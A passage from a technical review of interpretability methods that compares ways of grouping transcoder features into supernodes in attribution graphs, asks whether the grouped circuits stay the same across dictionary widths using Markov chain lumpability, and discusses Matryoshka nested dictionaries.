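| Companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for supernodes are somewhat inflated because they use the best of seven combinations of concepts for each pair, while the random features had only three attempts per pair. Both methods could search for the best strength. When Birardi and Paulo used all three concepts for every pair and still searched for the best strength, the success rate was 43.1% for capitals, 15.6% for books, 25.8% for companies and 11.1% for paintings. The advantage over the controls is still large for capitals and companies but small for paintings.

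In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did. So if suppressing a group of features makes the correct answer less likely, that is weak evidence that researchers grouped the right features. Getting the model to produce a specific different answer is stronger evidence, because this is much less likely to happen by accident.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human-made ones only for the Dallas prompt. Their method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes, while a human annotator had placed 21 in five. The automatic grouping had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the annotator's. These scores count only grouped features, so a larger grouping has an advantage.

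In the swap test, which started from each of the other 49 states, the automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin 40 times and the human groups 38 times. The human groups used an average of about four amplified features per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups. When the researchers kept the human-selected features but shuffled the group labels, no attempt succeeded. This is good evidence that how the features are grouped matters, but it comes from one target graph, and the automatic method supplied the groups for the other 49 states in every case.

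It is less clear how probe prompting compares with other automatic methods. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about an earlier version, claimed better interpretability scores than geometric clustering. The 2026 paper does not include this comparison, and Birardi and Paulo say that the field has no standard clustering method to compare against.

### Grouping by causes and effects

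*ADAG* ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs"; Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by their role in the computation, without first interpreting them. For each prompt, it gives each feature an attribution profile made of two lists of numbers. The first list shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the feature's activation, and the second shows how much the feature contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.

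Both lists include indirect effects, which matter a lot in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half the time. The usual list of tokens that a feature directly promotes would leave out much of such a neuron's effect.

To compare features $i$ and $j$ on a prompt $c$, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and that of their output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. If the results are $a_c$ and $b_c$, the overall similarity is

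$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both features. The fraction is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both similarities are high. If two features have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, their harmonic mean is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. If they have opposite effects on the output, $b_c$ is zero and so is the result. This builds the same-sign requirement into the measure.

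ADAG then treats the similarities as link strengths in a network and uses spectral clustering to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups. One language model describes what activates each group and what it promotes, and another checks each description by using it to predict the group's profile.

Arora and colleagues tested several clustering methods on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, ADAG's method almost never grouped two features with entirely opposite effects on the output. With K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, 10.3% of pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, and group sizes were much more uneven. But ADAG's groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means that features are about as close to a neighbouring group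 as to their own.

For the question about Dallas, the model normally answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Switching off the group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first word of capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

ADAG is fast enough to cover large sets of prompts. Tracing 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four Nvidia H100s, roughly two seconds per problem, not counting the clustering and descriptions. All the tests used MLP neurons. The method should also work with transcoder features, but split features could cause a problem that might not show up in tests on neurons.

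If two features never appear in the same graph, ADAG sets their similarity to zero. Exclusive splits produce many such pairs. For example, two of Haiku's narrow "during" features would have a similarity of zero if they were active on different prompts, even though both promote the same word. The clustering could still group them if both were similar to a third feature that appears on both prompts. Without such a feature, wider dictionaries might produce more features with no measured connection between them.

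### Grouping by descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the simplest method. They ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the grouping. The model first writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, names some supernodes, and assigns relevant features to them.
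2. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. It can add each feature to an existing supernode, leave it out or, in rare cases, start a new supernode.
3. It reviews the whole grouping, merges equivalent supernodes, removes irrelevant ones, and moves misplaced features.

The model also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens, so it can adjust how fine the groups are. For the Dallas prompt, features for neighbouring southern states might form a single group while Texas has its own. Features that promote a word can be grouped only with each other, which keeps "Texas" separate from "say Texas".

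Grouping the features in a graph costs 3 to 6 cents for about 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585. At these prices, Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text completions and use another language model to select the most unusual ones for human review.

They compared the method with human annotation on 15 Gemma 2 2B graphs that Hanna and colleagues had released with their library. First, a language model describes each supernode as a whole. In the feature test, a language model is given this description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the supernode. In the text test, it must pick which five of ten texts activate a feature in the supernode. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the feature test and 50% on the text test.

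| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Language model, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

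The automatic groups did much better than the human ones on the feature test. But that test favours them, because the method forms groups from descriptions and the test is then to pick the description that fits. Human annotators may have grouped features for reasons that aren't in the descriptions, such as their edges. On the text test, which uses the original texts instead, the automatic and human groups scored about the same. Both tests measure whether the members of a group have similar meanings, not whether they play the same role in the computation.

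When Patel and colleagues gave the model more features from each graph, it mostly added them to existing groups. The number of grouped features rose almost eightfold, from 26.9 to 207.5 per graph, while the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. This doesn't show that the groups would stay the same in a wider dictionary, because the experiment varied only how many features the model received from the same dictionary. The additional features were less influential than the first 50, rather than finer versions of them. Patel and colleagues also instructed the model to create new groups only rarely after the first phase, so the small increase is partly a result of the procedure.

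A further test used 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the others, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method did not group, and in the last, the pruned graph had no such feature.

Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. The increase is more informative because Birardi and Paulo found that even random features can suppress an answer. These questions are a fairly easy case because the intermediate step is a named place with features that are simple to describe.

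### Similar meanings and similar roles

Features can have similar meanings but different roles, or different meanings but the same role. Each method handles some of these cases better than others. The table lists the mistakes the methods seem most likely to make, based on how they work. Nobody has measured how often these mistakes occur.

| Method | Features it might wrongly merge | Features it might wrongly separate |
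|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Those that promote a word and those that suppress it | Those for different parts of the same name |
| ADAG | Those for successive steps on one path | Those that never appear on the same prompt |
| Descriptions | Those for the same topic at different steps | Those with several unrelated meanings |

Features that suppress an answer show how features can have similar meanings but different roles. ADAG found a group of neurons that suppress southern capitals, and switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Probe prompting could easily put such features in the wrong group, because its rules depend on where a feature is active, not on its effect on the output. A feature that fires just before "Austin" could be named "Say (Austin)" even if it made the model less likely to produce that token. Descriptions are safer here because they include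 the tokens that each feature directly suppresses.

ADAG has difficulty separating features that represent successive steps in the model's reasoning. A feature for Dallas and a feature for Texas can both get their input from the token "Dallas" and both raise the probability of "Austin". Their profiles would then look alike, even though one feature comes before the other. This may be why ADAG produced a single "Dallas Texas" group, while human annotators of the same circuit had separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas". The merged group doesn't show whether the model identifies the state before the capital. Direct edges between the features would show the order, but the profiles don't include them.

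Features with the same role but different meanings are hardest to group with methods that depend on names or descriptions. Probe prompting put "Finn" and "uckleberry" in separate groups, with 64 and 65 features, although both refer to the same character. A description-based method would probably leave the feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" out of the group, because its description would be about something else. ADAG could include it, because it groups features only by their causes and effects on the traced prompts.

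Grouping features by topic alone can merge paths that work separately. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, but the features in all of these paths are about numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, while the paths for size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Patel and colleagues found that their method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic circuits.

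Human annotators also find these distinctions difficult. Ameisen and colleagues first thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because the texts that activated it often continued with such a sum. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on every two-digit addition problem, an exhaustive check that isn't possible for most subjects.

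ADAG's profiles captured more of this structure. With 256 groups for the 10,000 addition problems, one group was active when the sum was even and another when it was close to 40 or 140. But for 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single group left the model's top answer at 42. The groups match recognisable parts of the calculation, but the model may combine enough of these parts that no single one determines the answer.

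## Whether grouping gives the same circuit at every width

No published study appears to have traced the same prompts with transcoders of several widths, grouped the features and compared the resulting circuits. A theorem about Markov chains answers part of the question by giving a condition under which grouping leaves influence unchanged. The evidence on the rest is indirect, mostly from SAEs and mostly about dictionaries of equal width.

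### Three standards of sameness

Two grouped graphs could match in three ways:

- They have the same groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".
- The connections between groups have the same strengths, so "Texas" supplies the same share of the input to "say Austin" in both graphs.
- Interventions have the same effects, so suppressing "Texas" changes the model's output by the same amount.

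A circuit that is the same at every width would meet all three standards. Matching group names are the weakest evidence, because many of the names repeat words from the prompt. When Patel and colleagues ran their description-based method on about 200 addition problems, it produced 1,885 supernodes. About 65% were named after surface tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and only 12 were named after a step in the arithmetic. Groups for tokens would probably appear at any width, so two graphs could share most of their group names and still show the model adding in different ways.

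Two groupings can also have the same effect on the answer even when their groups differ. Birardi and Paulo compared a small human grouping with a much larger automatic one on the Dallas prompt, and the two redirected the answer almost equally well. Whether the answer flips is a coarse measure, so a comparison between widths should also measure how much each output changes.

### When grouping preserves influence

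The influence calculation rescales the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, which lets them serve as probabilities. A random walk can then start at an output node and step backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share of the current node's input. The walk stops at a token or an error node, since neither has inputs. A node's logit influence is the probability that the walk passes through it, and the replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token.

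A walk like this is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current position. In 1960, Kemeny and Snell worked out the condition under which states can be merged into groups without changing how the process moves between the groups, a property known as lumpability. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem, which requires that, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving to the second. In one example, "Rain" and "Snow" can be merged into "Bad" weather because they are equally likely to lead to sun.

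For an attribution graph, this means that every member of a group must draw the same total share of its input from each other group. Let $A$ be the matrix of input shares, with a row for each target. Let $Z$ have a row for each node and a column for each group, with a 1 where the node belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The condition is then

$$AZ = Z\hat{A}$$

where $\hat{A}$ contains the shares between groups. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) gives the same identity for Markov chains in general. Multiplying by $A$ again gives $A^2Z = Z\hat{A}^2$, and the same holds for every higher power. Adding up all the powers gives $BZ = Z\hat{B}$, where $B$ is the influence matrix of the full graph and $\hat{B}$ that of the grouped graph. The influence of a group in the grouped graph therefore equals the sum of its members' influences in the full graph.

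This is an application of a known theorem, though no paper on transcoders appears to have applied it this way. It explains why some splits are harmless. If one target gets 0.6 of its input from a single "Digital" feature and another gets 0.2 from each of three, both get 0.6 from the "Digital" group. The members of a group can even feed different targets, as long as the members' own inputs match.

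Taken strictly, the condition rules out edges inside a group. Information only moves forward, so the earliest member can't draw on the others. Since all members must have the same shares, the later ones can't draw on each other or on the earliest member either. But analysts prefer to group features that promote each other. Following each path back until it leaves the group solves this problem.

For example, suppose $t_1$ draws 0.6 of its input from group $S$ and 0.4 from group $R$. Suppose $t_2$, in the same group as $t_1$, draws 0.5 from $t_1$, 0.3 from $S$ and 0.2 from $R$. Through $t_1$, it gets another 0.3 from $S$ and 0.2 from $R$, so its total shares from $S$ and $R$ are also 0.6 and 0.4. If the output draws only on $t_2$, each walk enters the group once, so the group's influence should be 1. Adding the members' scores would give 1.5, because half of the walks visit both members.

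Grouping can also be exact when the members have different inputs. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) describes a case in which each jump into a group lands on its members with fixed probabilities, wherever the jump started. In an attribution graph, this would mean every later node takes input from the members in the same proportions. Averaging the members' inputs in those proportions then gives the right influence. *Markov chain aggregation and its applications to combinatorial reaction networks* (2013) proves that the members' probabilities can also be recovered from the group's if the starting distribution has the same proportions.

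Real features are unlikely to meet either condition exactly, and the errors can build up along a path. Suppose that, to match its group's average shares, any member would need 5% of its input moved from one source group to another. The error in any one token's influence is then at most 5 percentage points per step of the walk. For one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. At those lengths, the error could reach about 12 points with the CLT and 19 with per-layer transcoders, so grouping should be safer in CLT graphs, all else being equal.

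### A grouping that gives the wrong answer

Suppose a wide dictionary has two features that an analyst puts in the same group because they respond to similar text:

| Feature | Share from $S$ | Share from $R$ | Output it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | $X$ only |
| $t_2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | $Y$ only |

Neither output has any other input. In the full graph, the influence of $S$ on $X$ is 0.9. If the group weights its two members equally, it gets half its input from $S$, so the grouped graph shows an influence of 0.5 on both outputs. The grouping fails both conditions, because the members have different inputs and the outputs use the members in different proportions. A reader of the grouped graph would expect suppressing $S$ to affect $X$ and $Y$ equally, but in the full graph $X$ depends on $S$ nine times as much as $Y$ does.

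The total influence doesn't reveal the mistake. If $X$ and $Y$ are equally probable, the average influence of $S$ on the two outputs is 0.5 in both graphs. A grouped graph that weights members by their influence and keeps the edges inside each group gives every group the right total influence, even if the groups are random. Comparing total influence therefore can't test a grouping, so researchers need to check each output separately. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* makes a related distinction between strong lumpability, which holds for every starting distribution, and weak lumpability, which may hold for only some. In an attribution graph, the starting distribution is the choice of outputs.

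Two dictionaries can also give the same wrong circuit. A narrow dictionary might have a single feature in place of $t_1$ and $t_2$, with half its input from $S$ and half from $R$. Its graph would match the grouped graph from the wide dictionary in both groups and strengths, and both graphs would hide the separate paths to $X$ and $Y$. Suppressing $S$ in the original model and measuring both outputs could expose the error. Broad groups make a match more likely, and if all features were in a single group, every width would give the same circuit.

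### What grouping can undo

The two conditions help to sort the changes that a wider dictionary can cause.

| Change in the wider dictionary | Can grouping undo it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An overlapping split into features with equal roles | Yes | Their inputs match, or later nodes use them in the same proportions |
| An exclusive split | Yes, if the finer feature joins the right group | One node replaces another |
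| Absorption | No | The general feature has no node in the absorbed case |
| One feature that combines two | Only by merging their groups | A node can't be divided between groups |
| A concept that only one dictionary has | No | There is nothing to match it with |
| A split into features with different inputs | No | Averaging hides the separate paths |
| A smaller share of input from error nodes | Partly | Shares can be recalculated without error nodes, but the missing input may have had different sources |

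Absorption is difficult to fix by grouping because the missing node may have been a whole step in the circuit, such as "starts with S" on the word "short". An analyst could add the "short" feature, which also writes that information, to the "starts with S" group. But the feature carries other information about the word, so suppressing the group could have side effects that it wouldn't have in the narrow dictionary.

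Features for combinations cause a similar problem, because a "blue square" feature belongs in both the "blue" group and the "square" group. To make the graphs comparable, the analyst would have to merge "blue" and "square" in the narrow dictionary's graph too, which loses the distinction between colour and shape. Leask and colleagues similarly swapped each group of linked features as a whole in their stitching experiments.

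The share of input from error nodes can change the strength of every connection, even if the circuit stays the same. Suppose a group draws 0.4 of its input from $S$, 0.2 from $R$ and 0.4 from error nodes. With a wider dictionary, these shares might become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Excluding error nodes, $S$ supplies two thirds of the remaining input in both graphs, so the graphs agree. But if the shares instead become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the share from $S$ excluding error nodes falls from 67% to 44%, probably because the error nodes had contained information that belongs to $R$. No grouping of the narrow dictionary's features could have corrected this, so a comparison should report the shares both with and without error nodes.

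### The closest measurements

Some studies have compared features, but not circuits, at different widths. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in SAEs for a model of molecules, more than 80% of the features at layer 1 had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary twice as large. Agreement was lower at the other layers compared, and features with similar decoder vectors may still be active on different inputs.

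*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds an important baseline, the agreement between SAEs of the same width trained from different random seeds.

| Features in the SAE | Matched in a second SAE of the same width | Matched in all larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At the largest width, nearly half the features had no match in a second training run. A researcher who compared this SAE with a wider one could easily attribute differences to width that a new seed would also cause. The two columns come from different matching procedures, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of width. The largest SAE also allowed 64 active features per input instead of 32, which could account for some of the drop.

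The closest work on graphs is by Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li's graphs connect SAE features at one layer of Pythia-70M to SAE features at the next, without transcoders or supernodes. One theorem applies to any two dictionaries $a$ and $b$ for the same layers, even if their widths differ. If each decoder vector in $a$ is a combination of those in $b$, and the same is true of the encoder vectors, then

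$$W_a = N\,W_b\,M$$

Here $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the two tables of connections, $M$ describes the decoder combinations, and $N$ describes the encoder combinations. This is more flexible than grouping because one feature can contribute to several others, as a "blue square" feature would need to.

The experiments compared dictionaries trained with different seeds, all at a single width of 16,384 features. A score of 1 meant that the connections of one dictionary could be reconstructed perfectly from those of the other, and 0 meant that the reconstruction was no better than an empty graph. For the full tables of connections, using combinations of features scored 0.57, while pairing features one to one scored 0.22. For the connections between one dictionary's active features, combinations scored 0.85 when they could use every feature in the other dictionary, but 0.47 when they could use just its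 active features.

The score of 0.47 is more relevant to attribution graphs, which normally contain only active features. Li traced most of the loss to features just below the TopK cut-off. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss. When two graphs of the same prompt disagree, a feature missing from a group may therefore have only just failed to activate. Grouping might reduce the effect of such features, but Li didn't test this.

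The closest test of a fixed grouping rule comes from Patel and colleagues, who applied their method to transcoder features and to MLP neurons on the same 100 questions about capitals. The method grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. Some groups in the transcoder graphs were missing from the neuron graphs, such as the group for Vermont in the question about Burlington. The comparison changes both the type and the number of units, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it shows that the same grouping rule can produce circuits with different intermediate steps for the same prompts.

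For interventions, the best available comparison is again between seeds. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired the features of SAEs trained on two image models by the similarity of their decoder vectors. Li then switched off each feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's output. The effects counted as equivalent if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25$$

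where $\delta$ is the change caused by the first feature, $\delta'$ is the change caused by its partner, and the sums run over a set of images. A partner with an effect in the same direction but half as large would just pass. Depending on the model, layer and width, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs with random decoder vectors. Matching features can therefore have the same effects, but similar decoder vectors alone don't establish it.

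### Choosing groups after seeing the circuit

Suppose an analyst finds a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin with a narrow dictionary, then looks for the same path with a wide one. Analysts choose their own grouping criteria, so the analyst may group features in the second graph to match the path they expect. Finding the path again therefore shows only that the second graph is compatible with the first.

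Patel and colleagues give a small example of how much this freedom matters. In two of the questions about capitals, people who knew what to look for found an intermediate step that the automatic method had missed. In a comparison of widths, both cases should count as failures of the grouping rule, because researchers might otherwise search harder at the width where the expected group is missing.

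Published circuits are also hard to use as evidence, because they depend on the analyst's choices. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their supernodes make sense. They also choose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain a mechanism, but two analysts could leave out different parts and so draw different diagrams from the same graph.

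A grouping made with knowledge of the expected circuit can still be useful as a hypothesis. The analyst could write down the grouping rule and apply it unchanged to new prompts and to a third width.

### A fair test

The ideal test would separate the effect of width from the effects of training, pruning and the analyst's choices. It could go as follows:

1. Train transcoders of at least three widths on the same layers of the same model, with the same data, number of training tokens and L0. Train at least two at each width from different seeds.
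2. Choose the prompts in advance, including cases where absorption is likely, such as spelling, and cases where several paths work in parallel, such as addition.
3. Prune every graph to the same completeness score, and record how much influence comes from error nodes.
4. Apply one grouping rule, fixed on other prompts, without telling the annotator or language model which dictionary each graph came from.
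5. Match groups between graphs by when they are active and what happens when they are suppressed, and allow groups to remain unmatched.
6. Compare the groups, the strengths and the intervention effects on a separate set of prompts.

Separate prompts matter in the last step because groups matched by their effects will have similar effects on the prompts used to match them. Li's formula could then score interventions on whole groups, with $\delta$ as the change in the model's logits. Each comparison should also include random groups with the same number of features in each layer, like those Birardi and Paulo used in their swap tests. The random groups would help show whether a wide dictionary's groups have larger effects just because they contain more features.

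With TopK dictionaries, researchers should also include inactive features when they measure how an intervention changes a group. In Li's language-model study, switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A finer version of a feature could become active after an intervention and keep its group active, even though it had no node in the original graph.

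A wider dictionary may need more training, so training every dictionary on the same number of tokens could leave the wider ones undertrained. A second comparison could use dictionaries that were each trained until their loss stopped improving. If the circuits agree in this comparison but not in the equal-token one, the difference probably comes from insufficient training and not from width itself.

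The overlap in groups between widths should be compared with a baseline, the overlap between training runs at the same width. If two runs at one width share 80% of their groups and dictionaries of different widths share 78%, width has little effect beyond the ordinary variation between runs. If different widths share only 50%, the effect is substantial. The baseline should be measured at every width in the comparison, because wide dictionaries may vary more between runs.

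Two runs may not be enough to measure that variation. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) ran the same intervention test on 15 SAEs, covering three widths, three sparsity levels and extra seeds. With 2,048 features, 32 of them active, three seeds scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. The first two alone would have suggested a variation of about one point instead of eighteen. Reconstruction error also didn't predict which SAEs would do well, so researchers can't avoid the problem by picking the run with the lowest error.

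The grouping step also needs a baseline. When Patel and colleagues skipped their method's final review, the average number of groups per graph rose from 8.3 to 11.1, even though the dictionary stayed the same. Running the grouping several times on each graph would show how much of the disagreement comes from the annotator.

Researchers could run a smaller version of the test with existing transcoders, such as Hanna and colleagues' two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B or those in Gemma Scope 2, but these don't seem to include a second training run at each width. Li had to train new SAEs for the language-model study because no public release included a second seed, and a proper test of transcoder circuits would probably require training new transcoders too.

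## Alternatives to choosing a single width

Two approaches avoid choosing a single width. One is to train a nested dictionary, which contains several smaller dictionaries, so one training run produces both broad and narrow features. The other is to use the model's neurons instead of dictionary features, because the model's design already sets their number.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features of an SAE in a fixed order and chose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, of which the largest is the full width. The first $m$ features must reconstruct the input on their own for every size $m$ in the set. With $v_i$ for the decoder vector of feature $i$, the loss is

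$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $b$ is the decoder's bias and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a term that helps to prevent dead features. The loss needs no sparsity penalty if the activation function already limits the number of active features, as BatchTopK does. The earliest features contribute to every term of the sum and the last ones to only one. Early features therefore have to be useful without later ones, while later features can specialise.

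In a nested transcoder, the features read the MLP's input $x$ and the target is its output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The same idea would extend to a CLT by using the first $m$ features of every layer and adding up the errors over all layers.

A small example shows why nesting discourages absorption. Let $p$ stand for "starts with S", and let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ stand for what else is distinctive about "short", "snake" and "stone". These three words make up half of the inputs in equal shares, with activations $p+d_1$, $p+d_2$ and $p+d_3$. The other half are other S-words, with activation $p$. All four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dictionary has four features, and the nested sizes are 1 and 4.

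| Decoder vectors, in order | Error with all four features | Error with only the first | Active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $p$, $p+d_1$, $p+d_2$, $p+d_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary has absorption. Its first feature, "starts with S", must be off for "short", so it recovers nothing of that word on its own. An ordinary loss is lower for this dictionary because it has the same error as the first dictionary and fewer active features.

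If each active feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the nested loss is $0.5 + 1.5\lambda$ for the first dictionary and $1 + \lambda$ for the second, so the first is better whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Above 1, the penalty for a feature that represents a single detail exceeds the error it removes, so the feature wouldn't be worth activating anyway.

Even with nesting, a parent feature's decoder vector can still include a little of each child's, because this slightly improves reconstruction when the parent is used without its children. When Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy, the ordinary SAE's parent features switched off whenever a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent features stayed on, and only a small overlap remained between the parent and child decoder vectors.

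### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five nested sizes from 2,048 upwards. The table compares one of them with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Both average 40 active features per token. The first two rows use the first-letter tests that Chanin and colleagues developed.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
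|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption by about 90%, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. They also seemed to have fewer combined features. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variation in the Matryoshka decoder vectors, compared with 55% for an ordinary SAE of the same size.

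In tests of dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every measure as width increased, while other types often got worse. This suggests that a researcher could use a wide Matryoshka dictionary without losing the general features. The advantage may not hold for every model, since Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on small models trained to play chess and Othello.

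Nesting requires choosing a set of sizes instead of a single width. Using three sizes instead of five made the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations more accurate but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions less accurate and the features less interpretable.

Nesting also doesn't guarantee that dictionaries will learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

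Other methods also aim for a hierarchy of features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) bases an SAE on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones left over. This would be harder in a transcoder. An SAE can subtract each feature's contribution from its input to find what remains, but a transcoder predicts a different vector from its input, so it can't calculate how much of that target remains.

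### Nested transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a nested transcoder on Qwen 3 4B with 262,144 features in each layer, 32 of them active per token. For each training example, they drew a random dictionary size between 20,480 and 262,144, rather than using fixed sizes, and kept the 32 strongest features in the dictionary of that size.

One study tested a nested transcoder on 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, it found the best-matching feature and checked the text that activated that feature most strongly. This text contained the phrase 21.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. The two transcoders detected the phrases equally accurately, so nesting mainly made the selected features more specific. The study's attribution graphs came from other transcoders, so the results don't show whether a circuit looks the same at several nested sizes.

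How well a nested transcoder would suit such a test depends on how it selects active features. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B select features once from the whole dictionary, and each smaller dictionary uses the selected features that it contains. If a transcoder were built this way, every feature node in the small graph would also be in the large one before pruning. In an SAE with 36,864 features, the first 2,304 supplied an average of 22 of the 32 active features per token. If a transcoder behaved similarly, making it 16 times as wide would increase the number of feature nodes by only about 45%.

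The Qwen transcoder selects its top 32 features again at each dictionary size, so some feature nodes could disappear from its graphs as the dictionary grows. The same could happen with separate TopK dictionaries of different widths.

### Broad and narrow features in one graph

A graph from a nested transcoder could contain a broad feature for "digital" and a narrower one for "digital" in company names, both active on the same token. Bussmann and colleagues didn't study attribution graphs, but we can see how to avoid counting the same effect twice by adding up the edges. Suppose a later feature receives 10 units of input from one layer at this position. The table shows three correct ways to draw that input.

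| What the graph shows | Broad feature | Narrow feature | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad feature only | 6 | hidden | 4 |
| Both features | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Both features as one group | 9 | included in the 9 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 10. A graph that showed the group with 9 units and the narrow feature separately with 3 would add up to 13, so every active feature must appear exactly once, either as its own node, in a group or as part of an error node. The two features also need no edge between them, because the broad and narrow concepts are related in meaning, not causally.

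Influence scores are safe to add when both features are at the same layer and position, because neither can affect the other. If the narrow feature is at a later layer, adding the scores could count some paths twice.

Interventions need similar care, because switching off the broad feature alone removes 6 units and leaves the narrow feature's 3 in place. In a dictionary with one combined feature for this case, switching that feature off would remove all 9. To make the two tests comparable, researchers would have to switch off the broad feature together with its active children.

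This requires knowing which narrow features belong to which broad one, and the order of a nested dictionary doesn't show this. Bussmann and colleagues drew feature trees for separate SAEs of increasing size by linking features whose activations were similar on the tokens where the narrower feature was active. Some narrow features had several possible parents, and the researchers assigned each of these features to the most similar parent. Assigning a "blue square" feature only to "blue" or only to "square" could hide half its role in a circuit.

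### Circuits made of neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Everyone who traces circuits in these neurons starts with the same units, whereas transcoder features can change with the width and the training seed. The neurons are also part of the MLP itself, so a graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes.

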